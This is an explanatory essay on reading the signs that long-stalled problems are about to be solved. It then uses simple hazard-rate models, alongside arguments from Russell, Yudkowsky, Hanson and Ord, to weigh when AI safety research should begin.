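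Sometimes the partial result is a reduction, a proof that solving one problem would also solve another. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. This connected an isolated puzzle to a subject in which many mathematicians had methods and reasons to work. Andrew Wiles started on the conjecture as soon as he heard, and had a complete proof eight years later. Few of the other mathematicians who knew about the reduction took it as a sign that a proof was near. Ribet later recalled that he, like most of his colleagues, had thought the conjecture completely out of reach.

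Reducing one unsolved problem to another helps only if the second is easier to attack. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have linked thousands of practical problems to P versus NP by proving that a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all. These reductions made the question more important, but nobody has yet used one to answer it.

### Shorter gaps between attempts

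When people learn from failure, each new attempt should take less time than the last, because they can reuse what worked. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, tested whether this pattern separates people who eventually succeed from those who don't. The study, which also appeared in *Nature*, used three large sets of records:

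| Who was trying | Attempts | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 139,091 scientists, 1985–2015 | 776,721 applications to the US National Institutes of Health | A grant |
| 253,579 innovators, 1970–2016 | 58,111 start-ups | A stock-market listing or a high-value sale |
| 3,178 terrorist organizations, 1970–2017 | 170,350 attacks | At least one death |

Their model treats an attempt as a set of parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last k attempts or makes a new one of random quality. If the best old version has quality x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the applicant makes a new one with probability (1 − x)^α. Better parts are therefore more likely to be reused, and α sets how strongly the choice depends on quality.

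The outcome changes abruptly when k passes 1/α. Below this threshold, applicants forget good versions before they can build on them, so quality levels off and each attempt takes about as long as the last. Above it, good parts accumulate and each attempt takes less time. In one simulation α was 0.6, so the threshold was 1.67. Applicants who looked back at one attempt stagnated, while those who looked back at two kept improving. Looking back at three worked as well as remembering every attempt.

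In the real data, the people and groups that eventually succeeded had started out no better than the others and had failed about as many times. But the gaps between their attempts shrank, and this difference was visible by the second failure in all three sets of records. Yin and colleagues then used only the timing of scientists' first three failures to predict who would eventually get a grant. Given one scientist who later succeeded and one who did not, their method would pick the one who succeeded nearly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

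If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and a forecaster sorts people into promising and unpromising, a "promising" result raises a 10% chance of success to about 17%, which is a useful but modest improvement.

The gaps are also a better guide to who will succeed than to when. In the model, each further failure shortens the next attempt and lowers its chance of success by the same proportion. With α at 0.6 and a long memory, the tenth attempt takes about 42% as long as the first and is about 42% as likely to succeed. The two effects cancel, so the chance of success per month stays the same, and the time already spent doesn't change the expected remaining wait. All three sets of records were consistent with this relationship.

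Grant applications also differ from famous open problems, because the institutes award grants every year and an applicant gets comments on a failed proposal. With an open problem, the gaps between attempts may depend mostly on money. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes one attempt to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1857, two in 1858, and one each in 1865 and 1866. A cable from 1858 worked for about a month. The promoter, Cyrus Field, then took years to raise money for another, so someone watching the gaps in 1864 would have thought the project was dying. It succeeded in 1866. AI has the opposite effect because it makes attempts so cheap that short gaps mean little, as the 172 failed attempts in Adamczewski and Bloom's test show.

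### Whether anyone has a reasonable attack

In a talk on research careers, the Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) said a problem is important only if someone has a "reasonable attack" on it. By that test, time travel, teleportation and antigravity weren't important, and he said nobody at Bell Labs had worked on them, though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. The best scientists, he thought, keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind, and when a new idea bears on one, they drop everything else to work on it.

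A stall may be about to end when able people suddenly change what they work on. Wiles did this in 1986, when he turned to Fermat's Last Theorem, but he worked on it in secret for about seven years, so nobody outside could have used the sign. Companies have even stronger reasons to hide such a change.

Hamming's test works best for identifying problems that are very unlikely to be solved soon. A forecaster can safely give antigravity a very low chance for the next decade, because nobody can name an experiment worth trying. The test is poor at separating problems with better chances. Physicists have had a reasonable attack on fusion since the 1950s, and anyone who took that as a sign of a coming solution would have expected power plants for seventy years.

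People also disagree about which attacks are reasonable. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu gave a good estimate of when programs would beat the best Go players, but he expected them to do it by brute-force search, as in chess. He thought Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role, yet AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. In superconductivity, physicists understood the standard theory to rule out superconductors that worked above about 30 kelvin. The two physicists who discovered the first ceramic superconductor had been trying oxides since 1983, when most of their colleagues would presumably have told a forecaster that there was no reasonable attack on the problem.

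Hamming also repeated a story, which he could not vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had data showing nuclear fission before anyone in Europe discovered it, but were busy building more equipment and had not analysed it. If the story is true, they had the best possible sign that the stall was about to end and didn't know it.

### Sudden jumps in long trends

AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its past trend, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, reaching 800 five years later is a hundred years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. The group examined 38 trends and found 63 events that caused a jump of more than ten years. Ten of these caused a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

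Twelve of the 38 trends contained one of these very large jumps. On average, a trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump in any year. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The group had collected about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, according to its account of its methods (AI Impacts, 2019).

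Some of the ten events were easy to foresee a few years ahead because the construction work was public. These include the giant steamship *Great Eastern* in 1858, the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, and the George Washington Bridge in 1931. Before the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, a newspaper had offered a large prize for it, and several teams were preparing.

The first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957, caused a jump in the speed of delivering a weapon across the ocean. A forecaster could have predicted this without inside information. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. To cross the Atlantic it must travel at about 7,000 knots, many times faster than any bomber. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and as Grace points out, someone who followed both trends could have predicted that the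 jump would come as soon as rockets had the range. This is again a measured quantity approaching a known threshold, but the quantity to watch was the range of rockets, not the record for crossing the ocean.

Other jumps were much harder to foresee. Governments secretly developed the atomic bomb and the Paris Gun, a German cannon that shelled Paris from 75 miles away in 1918. The superconductor that caused the 1987 jump followed a surprising discovery only a year earlier. The oldest of the ten is an Egyptian pyramid from about 2650 BC, and nobody knows what people expected before its builders started.

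A jump may itself be a sign that more progress is coming. Fourteen of the 20 trends with a jump of more than ten years also had a sharp change in their rate of progress at the time of at least one jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. AlphaFold's leap in 2018 was followed by an even larger one. But progress can also stall after a jump. Shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures, and nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

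Many stalls end without a jump. Chess programs' ratings rose smoothly past the human champion's. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. A forecaster who waits for a sudden break may therefore miss the end of a stall, even when tracking the right measure.

### What people noticed at the time

People recorded some signs of breakthroughs before the problems were solved, which contradicts the strong version of the common claim that such signs are visible only in hindsight. Yamashita's forecast for Go came five years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Bloggers were counting the remaining steps in protein prediction within weeks of AlphaFold's first contest. Brundage reports that, about a year before AlphaGo, experts on game-playing programs agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress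 in Go.

But others at the time read these signs differently. In July 2014 three researchers wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that Go programs had been improving more slowly for several years. They still expected programs to match the best players eventually. One of them, Jonathan Schaeffer, thought it might happen soon, though ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime. In May 2014 the blog post *The Mystery of Go* reproduced a *Wired* article in which Coulom guessed it would take ten years and the reporter warned that even this might be too optimistic.

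The comments under that post are typical of the evidence a forecaster has. One reader predicted that computers would never win. Another thought ten more years should be enough. A third, Alex Lamb, asked whether anybody had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own games. DeepMind used both in AlphaGo, which beat Lee almost two years after Lamb's comment. Lamb was curious how such a program would play, but he did not expect it to match the best existing ones or see the idea as a sign that the stall was ending.

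Hindsight therefore helps mostly in choosing among signs that people had already noticed. The sign with the best record in these cases is a new tool that has already produced a large gain on a fixed test, with a known score left to reach. But the cases are few and famous, and nobody has counted how often the same sign appeared in problems that stayed unsolved. Without that count, even this sign should raise a forecaster's estimate only moderately, and the forecaster should first ask specialists whether they know of an obstacle like the one that stopped progress on the twin prime conjecture at a gap of 246.

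| Sign | Evidence for it | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A measured number nears a known threshold | Laser fusion passed its ignition threshold 16 months before breaking even; the trend in Go programs' strength gave a date one year off | Tokamaks came close to breaking even in 1997 but had not done so by 2025; the twin prime gap stuck at 246 |
| A new tool | AlphaFold's first large gain came two years before its near-laboratory accuracy | Monte Carlo search in Go, which slowed after a few years; ceramic superconductors |
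| Partial results and reductions | Ribet's reduction came eight years before the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem; a large partial result came three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Small gains on the Riemann hypothesis from 1942 to 2020; thousands of problems linked to P versus NP |
| Shorter gaps between attempts | The timing of three failures identified later grant winners nearly 70% of the time | 172 AI attempts at 56 conjectures, all of which failed |
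| Somebody has a reasonable attack | Wiles dropped his other work after Ribet's result | Fusion power since the 1950s |

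## When to do safety research if the date cannot be known

Even the best signs that a stall is ending should raise a forecast only moderately, so safety researchers have to plan without knowing when AGI will arrive. They can start now and risk working on the wrong problem, or wait until advanced AI is visibly close and risk running out of time. People have argued over this choice for more than a decade, mostly without quantifying it.

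### Starting before the danger is visible

A distant problem can be urgent if solving it takes long enough. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the example of a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Russell writes that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He has also compared AGI to the arrival of aliens. In TIME's retelling, a superior civilization emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply.

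These comparisons show that a distant date is not enough reason to wait. But astronomers who had spotted an asteroid would know what was coming and when, while nobody knows when AGI will arrive or what it will look like. The unknown date is a reason to start earlier, though work done without knowing the system's design is more likely to address the wrong problems.

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that anyone who plans to wait is relying on some future event as the signal to begin, and that no agreed signal will come before AGI itself. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky says that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is,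 but that people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He expects AI to give only ambiguous signs that AGI is near. People can take each new achievement as progress towards AGI or as proof that the task was easier than they had thought, and he mostly took Deep Blue's victory at chess the second way. He also suspects that people who plan to work on safety later will keep putting it off. In the early years of his institute, donors who planned to give "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He would ask anyone who is postponing safety work to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can, and to publish it however bad it is.

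By 2026 people disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing AI systems should count as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but thinks the matter is already debatable. He compares the arrival of AGI to hikers climbing into a cloud, who cannot say at which step they entered it.

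Grace (2021) took Yudkowsky to mean that no development in AI will serve as an alarm by making it common knowledge that people can voice their fears without embarrassment. She replied that people came to take climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons seriously without any single such moment. Evidence and respectable opinion can build up gradually, and people could also try to create alarms on purpose. Yudkowsky seems to be right that there will be no such alarm, but concern can grow without one, though it may grow too slowly.

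### Waiting for something concrete

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks most safety research should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he argues that we will know more about AI later, and that resources we save now will give us more to work with then. Engineers usually look for dangers by going through a concrete design. They can ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts or strut breaks in a nuclear plant, but not if the plant is only an abstract idea. Hanson thinks a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it, and he asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 building one to study nuclear war or invasions of privacy by the police.

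Robin Hanson answered Russell's asteroid analogy in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a 2020 review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that the asteroid has a known path and date, whereas people who worry about AI have only a warning that some sort of "thing" will affect us somehow at some time, and that we will know much more about it a decade beforehand. In such cases, he thinks it is usually best to collect general resources and wait.

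Hanson thinks some people must keep asking whether the time to start has come. He thought ten to a hundred would probably be enough, perhaps with a system for tracking progress that would show everyone else when to start. He also worries about false alarms. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that now is the time to colonize space, and he fears people will have stopped listening by the time this is true. Ord has a similar worry about forecasts that name a single year, because if the year passes without incident, people may dismiss everyone who mentioned it.

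Much of the disagreement is about the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. If AGI takes two centuries on average and could arrive in a single leap at any time, that chance is half a percent every year, including next year. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), Hanson grants that this would be a reason to start safety research early. But he expects AGI, like most technologies, to come from a very large number of small improvements. The total wait would then vary much less, and someone who could tell that the field was only halfway there could rule out AGI in the next five years with some confidence. Hanson wonders why people who also reject the single leap still treat safety research as urgent.

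Hanson's plan works only if the people tracking progress notice in time. In 2019 he put AGI at least a century away, and he thought experienced researchers' judgments of the remaining difficulty were the best guide. But Forethought reports that the average Metaculus forecast of the time to AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. If it fell steadily, someone who had planned to start work when the forecast reached ten years would have seen it reach five about seven months later. Those forecasts may be wrong too, but they show that a tracking system could give little warning. AI can advance faster than people can build a research field, even without a sudden leap.

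### Ord's five factors

In the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asks which kinds of work people should do at which time, whereas both sides of this argument tend to treat safety research as one thing that people do either early or late. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord describes five factors that make the value of an hour of work on such a risk depend on its date.

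The reason to wait is nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may learn afterwards that another danger mattered more, that work on regulation would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. This favors doing research on specific problems later. It is a much weaker reason to delay gathering money, political influence or people with general skills, because a movement can use these for whatever turns out to be important.

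Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is going in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. Doing this early saves everyone years of going the wrong way. Self-improvement is anything that makes a person or an organization more effective over the long term, such as a degree, better management or a lower risk that the organization collapses. This work should also come early, because the benefit continues in every later year.

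Growth means using work now to get more work later. Ord estimated that invested money could buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. An early hour spent on recruiting might bring in a hundred hours, since recruits recruit others. Recruitment slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may change its values or fall apart. Even so, work on growth belongs mostly in the early years.

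Serial depth is the number of stages that must be done one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are. If safety requires a long chain of discoveries, extra researchers in the final year will not make up for a late start. Serial depth is the only one of the five factors that is a direct reason to do specific research earlier, and it is the one Ord was least certain about. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

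When Ord wrote this, a survey of experts had given a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early technical work that would itself help with direction or growth, by showing whether the danger was real, winning the field academic respect or helping with fundraising.

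AI has since changed in ways that support what Ord wrote about nearsightedness. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, did not exist in 2014, so anyone designing safeguards then had other systems in mind. Many current models write out their reasoning in words that people can read and check. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord called this an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. It is hard to see how anyone could have planned research around it in 2014.

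The evidence on growth is weaker. Ord recalls that ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord picked this example knowing that it had succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted the fields and organizations started around the same time that failed. In 2026 a forum that had copied the essay from the Global Priorities Project asked readers whether the decade's effort had gone to the right things, and they replied with opinions but no figures.

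### What a delay costs

Ord suggested that a quantitative model might help, and a simple one shows how much nearsightedness would justify waiting. Suppose AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, and safety research takes ten years and is useful only if it finishes first. Researchers who start now have a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of finishing first. If they wait ten years to start, the chance falls to 54% (0.97²⁰), because AGI must then take more than twenty years to arrive.

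Starting now is therefore better if early research keeps more than 54/74, or about three quarters, of the value the same research would have later. Researchers should start now if working without knowledge of the eventual systems reduces that value by a tenth, but wait if it reduces it by a third.

This threshold depends only on the hazard rate and the length of the delay, not on how long the research takes. With a constant hazard rate, researchers who reach the tenth year without AGI face the same odds as researchers who start today. The loss from waiting is therefore the 26% chance that AGI arrives in the meantime, whether the research then takes two years or thirty, and whether or not unfinished research is of any use.

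Published forecasts don't have a constant hazard rate, but we can treat them the same way. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Ord's essay divides the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early, by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones.

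| Forecast of AGI | Research needed | Delay | Finishes first if it starts now | Finishes first after the delay | Share of its value early work must keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 10 years | 10 years | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 3% a year | 10 years | 10 years | 74% | 54% | 74% |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 10 years | 35% | 12% | 35% |
| Either 1% or 10% a year, equally likely | 10 years | 10 years | 63% | 47% | 75% |
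| Alexander | 8 years, to the end of 2034 | 11 years | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Kokotajlo | 2 years, to January 2029 | 4 years | 72% | 37% | 51% |

At 10% a year, early research can lose almost two thirds of its value and still be the better choice. But both choices are then poor, because even research that starts immediately usually won't finish in time.

With two possible rates, the correct threshold is 75%. Treating the first-year chance of 5.5% as a fixed yearly rate would give 57%. The correct threshold is higher because in most cases where researchers finish in time, the rate is low, so a delay does little harm. Being unsure of the hazard rate is therefore a weaker reason to hurry than it seems.

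The spread of possible dates matters more than the average date. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 33 years. If it were certain to arrive in 33 years, researchers could begin the ten-year project in year 23 and lose nothing by waiting. Hanson's belief in steady progress therefore supports a delay only for someone who can tell how far along the field is.

Growth strengthens the case for waiting. Money invested at 3% a year after inflation buys 34% more research after ten years if researchers' pay has not risen, which almost exactly offsets the 26% chance of being too late. Recruiting can bring a larger gain, since a team that spends ten years recruiting and grows by 15% a year ends up four times as large. If four times as many people do four times as much research, the team can expect to do about three times as much by waiting, even after allowing for the risk.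 At a hazard rate of 20%, however, it would have only an 11% chance of getting those ten years, and should do the research at once.

If Ord was right that specific research in 2014 was worth only a tenth as much as later research, waiting ten years was the better choice at any hazard rate below about 20% a year, and hardly anyone then believed the rate was that high. The same calculation supports waiting much less now, because AGI is more likely to arrive in the next few years and the discount on early research should be smaller when researchers have systems much closer to AGI to work on.

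### Safety research can stall too

These examples mostly assume that ten years of research is enough. Nobody knows whether it is, because safety is itself an unsolved problem. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if somebody had built it that year. It also guesses that each year of research lowers this chance by about one percentage point, so eliminating it would take about fifty years at that rate. The paper calls these estimates very uncertain.

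If they are right, and AGI (treated here as equally dangerous) has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the research has only a 22% chance of finishing first. Unfinished research still helps. On the same figures, starting the research now rather than in ten years lowers the average risk when AGI arrives from about 31% to about 25%.

Progress may be much less regular than one point a year. Suppose safety depends on a single discovery, and researchers are equally likely to have a 10% or a 1% chance of making it each year. If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, they make the discovery first about 77% of the time in the easier case and 25% in the harder one, or 51% overall. If twenty years pass with neither the discovery nor AGI, they are probably facing the harder problem, and their overall chance drops to 32%. Safety researchers have to count their own years of failure as evidence that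 the problem is hard, as forecasters do with years of failure to build AGI.

The timing calculation leaves out another reason to start early. People who begin now will learn sooner whether safety is the harder kind of problem, while there may still be time to argue for delaying AGI. In Ord's terms, such research is partly course setting, and it can be worth doing even if its methods never apply to AGI.

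Counting on a late breakthrough, like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, ignores the stalled problems that remain unsolved. Those who say that no expert can foresee the date of AGI should also accept that no expert can foresee when safety researchers will succeed. Mathematicians also had no deadline, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still welcome after 167 years, but a solution to safety that comes a year after AGI may be useless.

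### Leaving the work to AI

Researchers now have the concrete systems to study that Hanson said were missing in 2019. They can test how a model behaves, read its written reasoning and try out safeguards on it. This work is most likely to remain useful if AGI comes soon. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that the closer AGI is, the more confident researchers can be that it will use the techniques they are working on.

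Some people go further and propose that AI should do most of the safety research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, which would work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but the idea still has supporters. If AI will soon do this research much faster than people can, human work today matters mainly as preparation for it.

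Suppose that in five years AI can do the ten years of research in one. Waiting for it gives a chance of 0.97⁶, or 83%, of finishing before AGI arrives, compared with 74% for starting now without its help. But an AI system that can do safety research can probably also help build more powerful AI. If that raises the chance of AGI in the sixth year above 14%, waiting becomes the worse choice.

Speeding up all research equally does not improve the odds of solving safety before AGI arrives. With a 10% yearly chance of solving safety and a 3% yearly chance of AGI, safety comes first about 77% of the time. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the odds are still 77%, and the outcome only comes sooner. Using AI for research helps only if it speeds up safety more than it speeds up progress toward AGI, so the plan depends on how people choose to use it.

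People must also be able to check the results. A computer could verify every step of the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can confirm that a safety plan will work on a system nobody has built. Ord told Wiblin that current models produce answers their users will find convincing, and that he expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, plus others only a specialist would notice. Newer models may make fewer errors, but a convincing plan that fails would be more dangerous than an obviously bad one, especially if the AI system that wrote it is unsafe.

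Ord also thinks that researchers who delegate a task miss the understanding they would have gained by doing it. A field that left all its research to AI might lose the ability to judge the results, which is a good reason to combine the two approaches. If people did the first half of the ten years' research before AI was ready, AI could do the rest in six months, and the field would still have people who understood the problem.

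Another proposal is to build AGI quickly and do the last of the safety work before fully releasing it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, recommends this under many of its assumptions. Its model counts only the interests of people alive today, and assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if the launch goes well. If an immediate launch has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in the model is 9.4 years, which reduces the risk to about 19%. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately despite the 50% risk, because people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer.

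The recommended delay ranges from none to almost a decade, depending on how fast safety progresses, which nobody knows. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction. A company that expects a rival to launch first may not wait at all. The paper also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Preparing for next year and for after 2040

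Ord (2026) advises against planning around any single date. He forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range is three to a hundred years away. He expects the uncertainty to last until it is too late for all but the bluntest responses. He therefore wants the people working on AI's dangers to pursue a portfolio of projects, some that would help if AGI arrived next year and others suited to arrival after 2040.

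He gives the example of a town near a volcano. Some experts say it may erupt within a year, others that it will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because a year is too short to build defences. It should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes later. The mayor should not pick the most convenient date just because the experts disagree.

Slow projects lose less value than people tend to assume. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time once the risk of being too late is counted. Projects meant for a late arrival of transformative AI should also depend less on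 present conditions. By 2035 other companies may be in the lead, the main techniques may have changed, and voters may want very different laws.

The early-arrival scenario deserves more effort than its probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years, and each doubling of effort on a scenario adds as much value as the last. If a doubling is worth twice as much in the early scenario as in the late one, the best plan divides effort in the ratio 0.2 × 2 to 0.8 × 1, which puts a third of it into the early scenario. If a doubling is worth five times as much, the early share rises to 56%.

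Nobody knows this multiplier, so people can use the portfolio idea to defend almost any mixture, including the one they already have. Ord thinks governments do far too little about an early arrival. He thinks people already working on AI safety may be doing too little about a late one, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what all of them are working on. He advises individuals to specialize in one horizon and let the community as a whole maintain the mixture, but a researcher who follows this advice needs to know which horizon others are neglecting.
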